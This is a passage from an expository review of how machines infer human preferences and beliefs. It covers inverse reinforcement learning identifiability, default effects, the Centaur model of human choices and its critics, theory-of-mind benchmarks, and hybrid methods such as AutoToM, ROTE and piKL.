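Errors about how much a person discounts future rewards, or about what their actions lead to, are more serious. However small such an error is, the standard models can't guarantee an inferred reward within 0.5 of the true one. Suppose a person values a reward one step away at 90% of its immediate worth, and the observer assumes 91%. The observer can't rule out a reward that pays 910 for entering a room and takes away 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At 91%, this reward is worth 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0, so it would not affect behaviour.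 At the person's real discount rate, it is worth 910 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 10. A machine that later planned with the correct rate could send the person to the room for those 10 imaginary units and ignore a real preference worth 1.

Nobody's preferences follow this pattern, and Skalse and Abate accept that excluding some rewards in advance might restore part of the guarantee. Their results concern the worst case, whereas Hong and colleagues' limit concerns an average under favourable conditions. Together, the results suggest that designers should worry more about how patient people are and what they expect their actions to do than about how consistent they are.

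### Adding hypotheses

Adding a default effect, d, to the drinks machine's model is the obvious repair, and it would improve the machine by making it uncertain instead of wrongly confident. But as long as coffee is always the default, the data determine only the sum u + d, which is 2.2, and every way of dividing it between u and d fits equally well. The machine's estimate of the user's taste would therefore depend almost entirely on its prior.

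Adding a hypothesis helps more when it predicts distinctive behaviour. Zhu and colleagues could infer how forgetful their simulated users were because forgetful users went back to check. The Twenty Questions study by Çelikok and colleagues provides some evidence from people, who did better when the AI's model allowed for strategic answers.

A more realistic model can also make preferences harder to recover. The person who gave in to the doughnut shop discounted delayed rewards hyperbolically, as people often seem to. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that such people's behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to work out the best course of action for them. So even an assistant with the right model of temptation may need to ask the person what they were hoping to eat.

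### Lowering confidence

A machine could treat surprising behaviour as a sign that its model is wrong. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes earlier robots that checked how well their hypotheses explained a person's input and flagged any input the hypotheses couldn't explain.

Suppose the kitchen robot also considers the possibility that neither the sink nor the stove explains the person's movements, and that each step is equally likely to go either way. Someone looking for their phone might step back and forth between the two. After 20 alternating steps, the evidence favours the new possibility by 11 to 1, and the robot would know not to switch off the stove, though it still wouldn't know that the person is looking for their phone. The same check should detect the panicking driver in the merging experiment, whose sudden stops don't fit any of the weights in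 the car's model.

The check doesn't help the drinks machine while coffee is the default, because the user's choices match its model's predictions. It would help only after someone changed the default, and by then the machine may have served some unwanted coffee.

A machine also wastes information if it lowers its confidence too broadly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes this problem in the human feedback that developers use to train language models. Some earlier methods assume a lower β for every judgment made in a situation likely to cause bias, so they also discount judgments from people who avoided the bias. The paper instead adjusts β for each response. This requires a way to recognise biased responses, so the method still depends on assumptions about which biases people have.

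### Asking questions

An assistant can also ask what someone wants, but it has to know what to ask about. Merker and colleagues studied a robot arm that learns from demonstrations how to carry a mug of coffee. A person demonstrating the task might steer carefully around a laptop but pay little attention to how close the mug comes to people. Ordinary methods would treat this neglect as a preference.

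The robot first looks for features that the person controlled inconsistently. It discards its conclusions about these neglected features, keeps what it has learned about the others, and assumes that features irrelevant to the task don't matter. It then shows the person pairs of movements that differ mainly in a neglected feature and asks which they prefer. It can also tell them which feature it is unsure about.

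In simulations, the preferences the robot inferred after five questions led to behaviour that scored 13.0% better, averaged over 20 set-ups, than behaviour based on a standard questioning method. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions. Twelve people then answered questions with and without the new starting assumptions and the explanations. Both significantly improved what the robot learned, and combining them helped more than their separate effects would suggest. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

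The study did not test whether the robot could identify which feature was neglected, because the researchers told it. In simulation, a robot that wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected discarded good information and needed more answers to recover it. Telling people to concentrate on one feature could also make the results worse. When only one feature was neglected, the results improved over the first few questions and then declined, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others.

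An answer to a question is also behaviour, and the robot needs a model to interpret it. If the drinks machine asked "Coffee or tea?" with coffee already ticked, it would get the same misleading data as before.

### Varying the situation

The drinks machine can learn more by selecting tea for one morning. If the user takes it, that choice favours the default explanation by about 10 to 1, and a second such morning raises this to nearly 100 to 1. With enough mornings of each kind, the machine can estimate both u and d. Mornings with coffee selected give u + d = 2.2 and those with tea selected give u − d = −4.2, so u is −1 and d is 3.2. Selecting the drink at random each morning would provide both kinds of data and require at most an extra button press from the user.

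*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied when such changes are necessary. Its simulated users repeatedly choose among several options and learn which tend to succeed. An observer sees the choices but not the results, and has to work out whether a user perceives the results correctly.

Suppose two options succeed 50% and 30% of the time, but a biased user mistakes one failure in five for a success. To this user, the options seem to succeed 60% and 44% of the time, so the user will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose options do succeed that often. Biechy and colleagues proved that no analysis of the choices can distinguish the two users. In their simulations, several methods trained on histories of up to 800 choices were right 50.0% of the time, the same as guessing.

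They also studied confirmation bias, in which a user discounts failures of an option they already believe in. In this case the observer can detect the bias by making the favoured option fail repeatedly, because unbiased users give up on it while biased users carry on. After 16 forced failures in a row, the observer could tell the two kinds of user apart about 95% of the time. A gentler version, which made an option fail only when the user chose it freely, took 27 rounds but imposed about 10 failures on an unbiased user instead of 16.

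An intervention may not expose every bias. For example, a user who overlooks some successes but always recognises failures reacts to forced failures just as an unbiased user would. Biechy and colleagues tested no people, but they warn that 16 failures in a row would frustrate real users and reduce their trust, and they think systems should never fabricate results. The drinks machine has a much easier task, because it can change the suspected cause directly without deceiving anyone.

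Combining several environments can make a person's rewards less ambiguous, but the earlier work that Skalse and Abate (2024) report on this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumed that the person's way of planning was known. By changing the default, the machine can measure the 3.2 units without learning whether they are a bias. The user may be choosing badly, or may enjoy not having to decide before their first drink of the day. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the machine needs some assumption about what counts as a mistake to tell which.

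### Do black-box models avoid the problem?

A black-box model that does not represent preferences still depends on assumptions, and these can be harder to find, so it is not necessarily safer.

Suppose engineers train a very simple network on the same mornings, with the selected drink as an input. Coffee was always selected, so the data can't determine what the network should predict when tea is selected. Engineers often add a penalty on large weights to stop a network from fitting noise. If the penalty covers both the network's general leaning towards coffee and its weight on the default, training will divide the 2.2 units equally between them, and the network will predict 50% coffee when tea is selected. If the penalty leaves out the general leaning, as is common, the network will predict 90%, while the true figure is 1.5%. The choice of penalty therefore acts as an assumption about how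 people respond to defaults, although nobody chose it for that reason.

An engineer can see that the formula in the drinks machine's original model has no term for defaults. They can also test the network by changing the selected drink and looking at its prediction. In both cases, they have to suspect that defaults matter, and a large network with hundreds of inputs requires them to think of far more such tests. The networks that learned online workers' choices between gambles also learned the workers' carelessness, which researchers discovered only when they tested the networks on other people.

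Black-box models have an advantage when the records are varied. If the default had changed from time to time, a network could have learned its effect without anyone suggesting that the default mattered, while the original model would have remained wrong no matter how much data it received.

A black-box model that only predicts behaviour can't be wrong about what people want, because it contains no assumptions about what they want. But using its predictions to help people requires such an assumption. If the drinks machine pours whatever its network predicts the user will choose, it treats the most likely choice as the preferred one. A user who would rather have tea but is predicted to choose coffee then gets coffee every morning.

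## Can a model trained on enough human behaviour replace psychological theory?

If more varied records could have taught the drinks machine's network about defaults, records from enough different situations might teach a network about people in general without a psychological theory. Researchers have tried this using the behaviour of artificial agents and, more recently, of tens of thousands of people.

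### Predicting agents with false beliefs

The network that Rabinowitz and colleagues trained in 2018 had three parts. One summarised an agent's behaviour in past episodes, another summarised what it had done so far in the current episode, and the third used both summaries to predict what the agent would do next. The network had no built-in assumption that agents have goals or beliefs.

One experiment adapted the false-belief tests that psychologists give to children. An agent that could see only nearby squares had to visit one place before going to the object it preferred. When it got there, the program sometimes swapped the objects. If the swap happened out of the agent's sight, the agent headed for where its preferred object had been, and the network predicted this. The network's predictions therefore depended on what the agent had seen as well as on where the objects were.

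These false beliefs all came from the agents' limited view, and the network was trained on many agents with that limitation. It may have learned only that distant changes don't affect behaviour. That rule would fail to predict the behaviour of an agent that someone had lied to.

### What Centaur predicts

Marcel Binz and colleagues applied the idea to people in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text containing 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices and called the result Centaur. Fine-tuning left Llama's original parameters unchanged and added new ones, which increased the total by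 0.15%.

They held back a tenth of the participants for testing and scored each model by its average −ln p per choice, where p is the probability the model gave to what the person chose. Lower scores are better. The percentages in the table are these scores converted back into typical probabilities.

| Test | Centaur | Llama, no fine-tuning | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
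| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | – |

When tested on new people, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The test with a new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets, which should matter little to a model that has learned the task. Adding a third option was a harder test, on which the psychological model did only slightly better than guessing. There was no psychological model for the logic questions because nothing in the training data resembled them.

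The comparison was somewhat unfair to the psychological models. Researchers usually fit these models to each person separately, but here each model had one set of parameters for all participants. Centaur's input included the participant's earlier choices, so it could adjust to that person during the session.

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur, itself a black box, to improve a psychological theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In all of them, the person had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert.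 A psychological model that averaged the two strategies can be stated in a sentence or two, and it performed about as well as Centaur. It scored 71.7 on a measure of error that penalises complexity, compared with 72.5 for Centaur and 181.7 for the original rule.

### Predicting the next choice or behaving like a person

A model can often predict someone's next choice from their last one. Suppose a person chooses between two slot machines 100 times and switches once, after the better machine stops paying. A rule that always predicts a repeat will correctly predict 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But a simulated player that follows this rule will never switch.

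In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur for this weakness by feeding its own choices back to it. In a game where the better of two machines became the worse one after 50 turns, Centaur shifted only weakly to the other machine, and in some runs it never switched. Llama without fine-tuning predicted choices less well but adapted more convincingly when it played. For this game, they compared the models with a simple learning program rather than with people.

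A second game did use human data. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they have more chances to use what they learn. Centaur did not show this difference. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in the same kind of game (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two results may be compatible, since a model can explore as much as people do overall without exploring more when it has more choices left.

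Namazova and colleagues also used a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data. The player must work out an unstated rule, such as sorting by colour, and notice when it changes. A specialised psychological model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did and played more like them. Centaur was much more likely than people to keep using a rule after it had changed.

Similarly, in the Minecraft experiments, the model that best predicted a builder's next action fell behind when it built a house alone. A robot could use a model like Centaur to anticipate a person's next move, but it might learn bad habits if it practised with Centaur instead of a person.

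### Did Centaur learn a shortcut?

Some critics think Centaur's predictions depend little on the tasks. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in the sequence of people's choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Centaur could beat specialised models even when its input included no description of the task.

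In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) altered the input for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions in one condition, kept only the list of past choices in another, and in a third replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, whatever else the text said. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two when it had only the past choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

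The misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it looks. The transcript below it showed a person who was not answering "J" every time, so a good predictor should have expected that person to keep ignoring the instruction. Removing the instructions also left the description of every trial in place. In a gardening task, for example, the text still gave each tree's leafiness and the points it would have earned, so a reader could work out most of the task. The condition with only past choices is stronger evidence. But Centaur did significantly better with the original text in every comparison, so it must have used some of what Liu and Ding removed.

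In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, said that four tasks could not refute the whole approach, but that the critics had done enough to "shift the burden of proof". The Centaur team did not respond to Live Science's questions.

Oh and Gobet (2026) have since run a broader test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, training 14 smaller models on Centaur's data and removing different kinds of information across 27 experiments. In the most informative condition, they kept the layout of the transcripts and the past choices but replaced what people saw and the results they got with generic placeholders. The models lost 75.7% of what they had learned, and their predictions became worse than chance. Some of that loss may be due to the placeholders themselves, which would have been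 unfamiliar to models trained on complete transcripts, but models that relied only on past choices should still have done much better. Shuffling the order of trials made a difference when people's earlier answers determined what they saw next, but not when the trials were independent.

So past choices explain part of Centaur's success, perhaps most of it in a few tasks, but probably not the whole.

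### How much behaviour is enough?

Oh and Gobet's results also suggest that more data of the same kind would not help much, since each doubling of the training data improved predictions by less than the one before. Model size hardly mattered either. With suitable fine-tuning, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur at predicting how new people would behave in familiar experiments.

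The models differed much more on 18 experiments from outside the training data. Eight comparable models had scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on familiar experiments but ranged from 0.79 to 1.03 on the new ones, where larger models did clearly better. Only three of the 14 models beat Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, an ordinary language model with no training on the experiments. So ten million choices were enough to predict new people but not to prepare a small model for new tasks. To get better predictions, a designer would need more kinds of situation rather than more participants.

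*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tests Centaur on a problem far from its training. It uses nine earlier studies in which people read computer code and then, for example, predicted its output or rated its readability. Centaur predicted people's answers better than Llama in seven studies, about equally well in one and slightly worse in one. Its average score was 1.63, compared with 1.85 for Llama. The difference is small compared with the variation between answers.

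Lehmen and colleagues also removed parts of the input to find the source of Centaur's advantage. Removing a participant's earlier answers hurt Llama more than Centaur, while removing the code or the task description generally hurt Centaur more. This is evidence against the idea that Centaur only continues a sequence. But Centaur's lead was especially large when the input contained no useful information, probably because it had learned that participants in experiments often answer with a single character. Some of its advantage therefore comes from predicting the format of answers. Centaur also lost its lead in a study of code patterns known to confuse people, the kind of case where an assistant would most need to predict a mistake. The comparison did not include a psychological model of how programmers read.

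### Prediction without human limits

Even perfect predictions would not satisfy some critics. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. A theory of how the mind works rules out some patterns of behaviour. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, but a network like Centaur could learn to predict data with that pattern as easily as real data.

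Binz and colleagues had found that, in four economic games, Centaur predicted people's answers 64% of the time but an artificial agent's only 35% of the time, so it does not predict that every player will act alike. This doesn't address the objection, which concerns what such a network could learn from different data.

A model's lack of human limits is a practical problem even for an engineer who needs only predictions, not explanations. According to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment because basic human constraints do not apply to it. Science (2025) reported that critics had found it could recall far too many digits and respond faster than any person. An assistant that used such a model to decide how many instructions to give at once would overload its user.

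Oh and Linzen (2026) point out that language models now predict the next word of a text far more accurately than people can, which makes them worse models of human readers. They attribute this accuracy to larger training data and stronger memory, and recommend different designs and training methods. Models based on computational rationality avoid this mismatch by starting from people's limits.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue against inferring human-like thinking from human-like answers. They suggest that regularities in the training data may account for some of Centaur's success. They also described one of Centaur's best-known tasks to other language models, without training them on it. These models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Binz and colleagues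 had also claimed that fine-tuning brought Centaur's internal activity closer to activity in people's brains, but Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues found that models without that fine-tuning could also match brain activity closely.

### Theory-of-mind tests

Centaur's training data mostly concern learning and decisions. Other researchers have asked ordinary language models about what people know, believe and intend. Hieu Minh Nguyen reviewed this work in *ToM4AI 2025*, a volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). In one study, models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 performed about as well as children aged seven to ten. In another, they matched adults on some standard tests of false belief and irony. Some models outperformed people on questions with six layers of mental states (what one person thinks another thinks a third believes, and so on). But most did much worse than people on harder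 tests written for language models.

Small changes to a familiar test could also cause mistakes. Tomer Ullman, the co-author who had played Frostbite, used a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Someone who has only read the label should expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that the person believed it held chocolate. Many versions of the original story appear in books and on the internet, so a model can learn the usual answer without learning why it is right.

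*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) reports that most researchers who have studied the question doubt that language models have a theory of mind. In Alon and colleagues' volume, John Muchovej and three colleagues tested GPT-4o and concluded that language models lack the core features of theory of mind. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models by late 2026, and newer ones may avoid their mistakes. A higher score would still be hard to interpret if the model had seen similar questions in training.

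### Keeping track of one person

Suppose Ana and Ben are writing a program together, and Ben changes a function so that it no longer sorts its results. In a written test, a model would be told that Ana was at lunch at the time and asked what she expects the function to do. An assistant working with Ana has to work out for itself that she missed the change. The evidence might be new code of hers that assumes a sorted list, which the assistant has to pick out from hundreds of other edits. Ana may then read Ben's notes and correct her belief without telling anyone. Anything the assistant says can also change what she believes, so it has to keep track of its own effect on her.

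Most theory-of-mind tests leave all of this out. Nguyen notes that they are largely limited to answering questions and recommends testing models as personal assistants or in simulated social settings. Cuzzolin describes DynToM, a benchmark that follows characters' mental states through a series of connected scenes because earlier benchmarks had not covered how these states change. That is closer to Ana's case, but the model still reads about the characters instead of working with them.

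There is less evidence from interaction with people. Nguyen cites research in which language models consistently beat human players at Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, but struggled with deception and persuasion. They may have won more through good strategy than by understanding the other players. The best evidence on working with a partner still comes from the cooking and building experiments described earlier, whose systems were not language models.

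Centaur's training also gave it little practice at inferring what an individual is like, because its data never follow the same participant from one experiment to another. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected data that do for *Cross-Centaur*. The published data cover 591 people, most of whom completed six tasks from two of four categories: slot machines, trade-offs such as risk against reward, finding patterns, and social decisions. Their model, Cross-Centaur, uses a person's behaviour in one task to predict what they will do in another. The table gives average scores (lower is better) for new people when the two tasks came from different categories.

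| Task to predict | Qwen3-8B, no fine-tuning | Centaur | Cross-Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines | 0.865 | 0.828 | 0.787 |
| Trade-offs | 0.754 | 0.802 | 0.720 |
| Finding patterns | 0.834 | 0.875 | 0.809 |
| Social decisions | 1.208 | 1.204 | 1.160 |

Centaur was worse than an ordinary language model at predicting people's behaviour on trade-off and pattern-finding tasks, so training on pooled behaviour does not reliably help with predicting an individual. Cross-Centaur did best throughout. Its advantage depended on having the same person's earlier behaviour as input, which suggests that it had learned something about individuals as well as the tasks. But the gain over Centaur was modest, roughly equivalent to raising the probability assigned to a person's actual choice from 40% to 42%.

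The participants typically took 36 minutes in total, and nothing they did was a response to the model. An assistant would have to follow someone for months while they learned, got tired and adapted to it. Most existing benchmarks also score only the predicted behaviour, according to *BehaviorBench* (2026), which adds tests of whether a model can infer people's hidden traits.

### Is there a model of minds inside?

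Designers don't give a language model a variable for what someone believes, but it might develop one during training. Researchers look for such variables with linear probes, which are simple formulas they fit to a network's internal activity to test whether it encodes a particular fact. If researchers can use a probe to detect from this activity that Ana thinks the list is sorted, and the model also represents that it isn't, then the network contains information about her belief that is separate from its information about the truth.

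According to the survey in Alon and colleagues' volume, researchers used probes to read characters' beliefs from language models' activity as the models processed stories. A probe alone can't show that a model uses this information, so the researchers also altered the activity in the direction the probe had found. This significantly changed how well the models answered questions about false beliefs, which suggests that the information affects their answers.

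The probes worked better on larger models and on fine-tuned ones. Even Pythia-70m, with only 70 million parameters, accurately represented the beliefs of an all-knowing observer. But an all-knowing observer's beliefs always match the facts, so representing them requires no theory of mind.

Language models also represent the people they talk to. In another study in the survey, probes identified characteristics of a text's author, such as age, gender and education, almost perfectly in the researchers' own data and with 80% accuracy in real conversations. Accuracy improved as a conversation went on, which is evidence that a model accumulates information about a particular partner, though so far only about fairly stable traits and not the person's current beliefs. Asano and colleagues could also read participants' general tendencies from Cross-Centaur's activity, and the cooking agent that Zhang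 and colleagues trained had formed an estimate of its partner's skill.

These findings do not show that a network has the kind of model used in inverse planning, because it can represent where Ana thinks an object is without consistently connecting that belief to what she wants and will do. They do weaken the distinction between black-box and psychological models, because a black box can develop parts that stand for mental states. Engineers would have to find and check those parts, whereas in a hand-written model they already know where the parts are.

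Centaur also does not prove that behaviour alone is enough. Before any fine-tuning, Llama scored 0.58 on new people, almost level with the 0.56 of the specialised psychological models. Like GPT-4o in the experiment with worded gambles, it had already learned a prior about people from human writing, so Centaur's success is partly due to the theories of mind that ordinary people hold and write down.

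A prior learned from text has its own errors. For example, writers tend to give reasons for what people do, even when the real cause is habit. The experiments used for fine-tuning may correct some of these errors, but Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their participants came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They also suggest training networks from scratch on the experiments alone. Comparing such a network with Centaur would show how much of Centaur's accuracy depends on what Llama had already learned from text.

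## How can learned and psychological models be combined?

Designers usually write the list of goals and beliefs for inverse planning by hand, so the kitchen robot could not infer that someone was looking for their phone. A language model could suggest the phone, because people have written so much about losing things at home, but it may fail to track who has seen what. Many combined systems therefore take their knowledge of people from a learned model and use an explicit procedure to keep the reasoning consistent. Pretraining a network on a theory's predictions, as with BEAST and the gambles, is simpler but requires an accurate theory.

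### Automating inverse planning

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to automate inverse planning for questions about characters in stories. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey then damages the petals without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange the roses in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh.

AutoToM first has the language model extract the observable facts, such as the state of the roses and what Kavya does. The language model then proposes the fewest mental variables that might answer the question, here what Kavya has observed and what she believes. It suggests a few possible values for each variable, and AutoToM discards the implausible ones. Finally, the language model estimates the probabilities needed for Bayes' rule, such as how likely Kavya is to believe the roses are fresh if she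 didn't see the monkey.

With these variables, both answers come out at 50%, so AutoToM looks for a better model of Kavya. It scores each candidate by

U = −H − 0.02 × (number of mental variables)

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that equals 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. The first model scores −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, which is below the required −0.693. AutoToM then adds Kavya's goal to the model. Her action now gives evidence about her belief, because someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would not use roses she knew were damaged. The probability that she believes the roses are fresh rises to 97% and the score rises to −0.195, so AutoToM stops.

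If extra variables don't help enough, AutoToM adds an earlier event and tries again. It starts from the last event because that event is often sufficient. In a story with 23 actions, a man who wants salmon is about to open the microwave, and from this alone AutoToM infers a 99.8% probability that he thinks the salmon is inside.

The required score is low. With three mental variables, AutoToM accepts an answer to a two-way question once the answer's probability reaches about 67%. The score rises with a model's confidence, not its accuracy, so a model that is confidently wrong will pass.

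The first version of AutoToM, which specifies its psychological model automatically, answered an average of 80.9% of questions correctly across five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it used. Its score rose only to 82.7% when researchers specified the psychological model by hand for each benchmark. On questions with four layers of belief, AutoToM scored 55% and GPT-4o 25%. AutoToM made about 30 calls to the language model for each question.

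AutoToM has no β to set, because the language model estimates how likely each action is. This makes the method flexible, but as in Tenenbaum's system, its assumptions about people come partly from the language model. AutoToM can add a goal, a belief, an observation or a belief about someone else's mind to its model of a person, but not a habit or the effect of a default. With the office drinks machine, it would depend on the language model to account for people being more likely to take coffee when it is preselected. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes suggests irrelevant hypotheses, estimates probabilities poorly when several hypotheses are similar, and leaves out variables that matter.

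### Understanding minds or keeping track of events?

AutoToM's advantage may have less to do with psychology than it seems. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suspected that these benchmarks mostly measure whether a model can keep track of events. In their system, PDDL-MIND, a language model translates a story into a list of formal actions, such as moving, opening something or telling someone something. An ordinary program carries out each action whose conditions are met and records where everything is and who has seen or heard what. The language model then answers the question from this record.

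PDDL-MIND raised GPT-4o's score from 61% to 88% on a benchmark about searching for objects at home, and from 42% to 89% on one about several people interacting. On the same two benchmarks, people score 83% and 94%, and the final version of AutoToM, which also used GPT-4o, scored 83% and 81%. PDDL-MIND needs only three calls to the language model and does no inverse planning.

Better records could not have fixed 27 of the 40 errors that Yi and colleagues inspected, because the record was already right and the language model reasoned badly from it. In one story, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there. The language model concluded that she was looking for chips. Inverse planning should do better, because someone who wanted the chips would probably have taken them.

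*UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) added rules for people's beliefs. One rule is that people who leave a room keep their old beliefs about what is in it. A language model helps translate the story and check the reasoning. With Anthropic's Claude Opus as that model, UserHarness averaged 95.9% on the five benchmarks Zhang and colleagues used, compared with 82.4% for the final version of AutoToM.

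But a version with no language model still averaged 75.6%. It answered at least 86% of questions correctly on four of the benchmarks and 7% on the fifth, whose stories are more varied. Qian and colleagues had refined its rules using the test questions, though not the answers. They acknowledge that such benchmarks may overestimate models' theory of mind.

### Writing a partner's behaviour as a program

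A machine can often predict what someone will do without knowing what they want. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person stepping into a crosswalk. A driver who doesn't know where the person is going can still predict that they will cross.

Jha and colleagues' method, ROTE, shows a language model a record of someone's movements and has it write many short Python programs that might have produced them. One program might describe patrolling the room clockwise, and another might describe carrying every pink block to a corner. Each program predicts exactly one action at every step. Because people don't follow routines perfectly, ROTE gives the predicted action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the other actions. It then uses Bayes' rule to weight the programs and combines the predictions of the most likely ones.

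Suppose there are six possible actions and ε is 0.1. A correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one by 0.02. If two programs start with equal weight and one predicts all ten moves correctly while the other predicts eight, the first ends up with about 2,000 times the weight of the second.

Jha and colleagues had ten people act out ten routines in a simple grid world. ROTE then predicted people's next moves about as accurately as other people did, and more accurately than an imitation network, a language model alone or AutoToM. It beat human observers on mechanical routines such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", but did worse when someone was patrolling clockwise or collecting pink blocks. When the researchers moved a scripted agent to a new grid, ROTE's programs still predicted its behaviour better than the other methods, though less accurately than before.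 Running a finished program takes very little compute, because it needs no further calls to the language model.

The test favoured ROTE in some ways. The participants were acting out routines, so their behaviour was bound to look like a program. The language models had only 8 to 16 billion parameters, which may have hurt AutoToM, since it gets every probability from the language model. ROTE also did best in a household simulator, but the agents there were language models, not people. Forcing ROTE's programs to follow a strict sequence of states made its predictions significantly worse there, and Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning might suit such settings better.

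A program can also learn a routine without learning the reason for it. Suppose someone goes to the fridge for milk every morning, and one day the milk runs out. A program that has learned only the routine will predict another trip to the fridge. A model that includes the person's wish for milk can predict a trip to the shop, and an assistant could use that prediction to offer to buy some.

### Planning that stays close to human play

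Like the imitation model of Minecraft builders, imitation models of chess, Go and Diplomacy players often do worse than the people they copy, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). Planning makes a program stronger but can also make it play unlike a person. The piKL method, which researchers later used for the most useful of the Minecraft builders, is a compromise between the two. It chooses the policy π that maximises

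expected reward − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

Here τ is the imitation model's policy. The penalty term D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from τ. It is zero if the two are identical and large if π often chooses actions that people rarely choose. The number λ sets how much each departure costs. For a single decision with known values, the best policy is

π(action) ∝ τ(action) × exp(value / λ)

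Suppose options A, B and C are worth 0, 1 and 2, and the imitation model predicts that people choose A 70% of the time, B 29% and C 1%.

| λ | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 31% | 1% |
| 1 | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 16% | 83% |

If τ made every action equally likely, this would be the formula for noisy rationality, with β = 1/λ. Unlike noisy rationality, which treats equally bad mistakes as equally likely, piKL makes a mistake more likely if people often made it in the recordings.

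*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) tested piKL on Diplomacy without negotiation. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation model and scored much higher in play. Even with λ at 0.001, it played better and more like a human than ordinary search did.

Meta's Cicero (2022) combined piKL with a language model to play the full game, in which players negotiate in writing. It used piKL to predict the other players' moves and plan its own, and the language model to write messages that fitted the plan. Over 40 online games, it scored more than twice the average of the human players. A later form of piKL, DiL-piKL, uses a range of values for λ instead of a single value.

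Diplomacy suits piKL because there are many recorded games and the rules define winning. A household robot has neither advantage. It can't learn a good τ without enough recordings of people at home, and it can't calculate the value of an action to its partner without knowing what the partner wants. The second problem didn't arise for the simulated builders in Minecraft because their target house was specified.

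### Suggestions that people can check

A formula like piKL's can also describe how a person responds to an assistant's suggestions. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, point out that a programmer may reject a sweeping rewrite because it would take too long to check, even if it would improve the code. They assume that the chance of acceptance is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(ΔV − ρ × g(d))))

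Here ΔV is how much better the suggestion is by the user's own standards, and d is how much the suggestion changes. g converts d into the burden of checking the change, ρ sets how much this burden matters to the user, and κ sets how consistently the user weighs benefit against burden. The assistant starts with a range of possible values for ρ, κ and the user's preferences, and updates them each time the user responds.

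The assistant can learn more from a rejection than from an acceptance. In the paper's example, the benefit equals the size of the change, the checking burden equals the square of that size, ρ is 0.5 and κ is 1. The table's last column gives the Fisher information, which measures how much one response is expected to reveal about ρ.

| Size of change | Benefit | Cost of checking | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ |
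|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0.06% | 0.3 |

Almost all users would respond similarly to the smallest change and reject the largest. The most informative suggestion is in between, at a size the user will probably reject. Zhu and colleagues proved that this holds under fairly general conditions, as long as the burden of checking a change eventually grows faster than its benefit.

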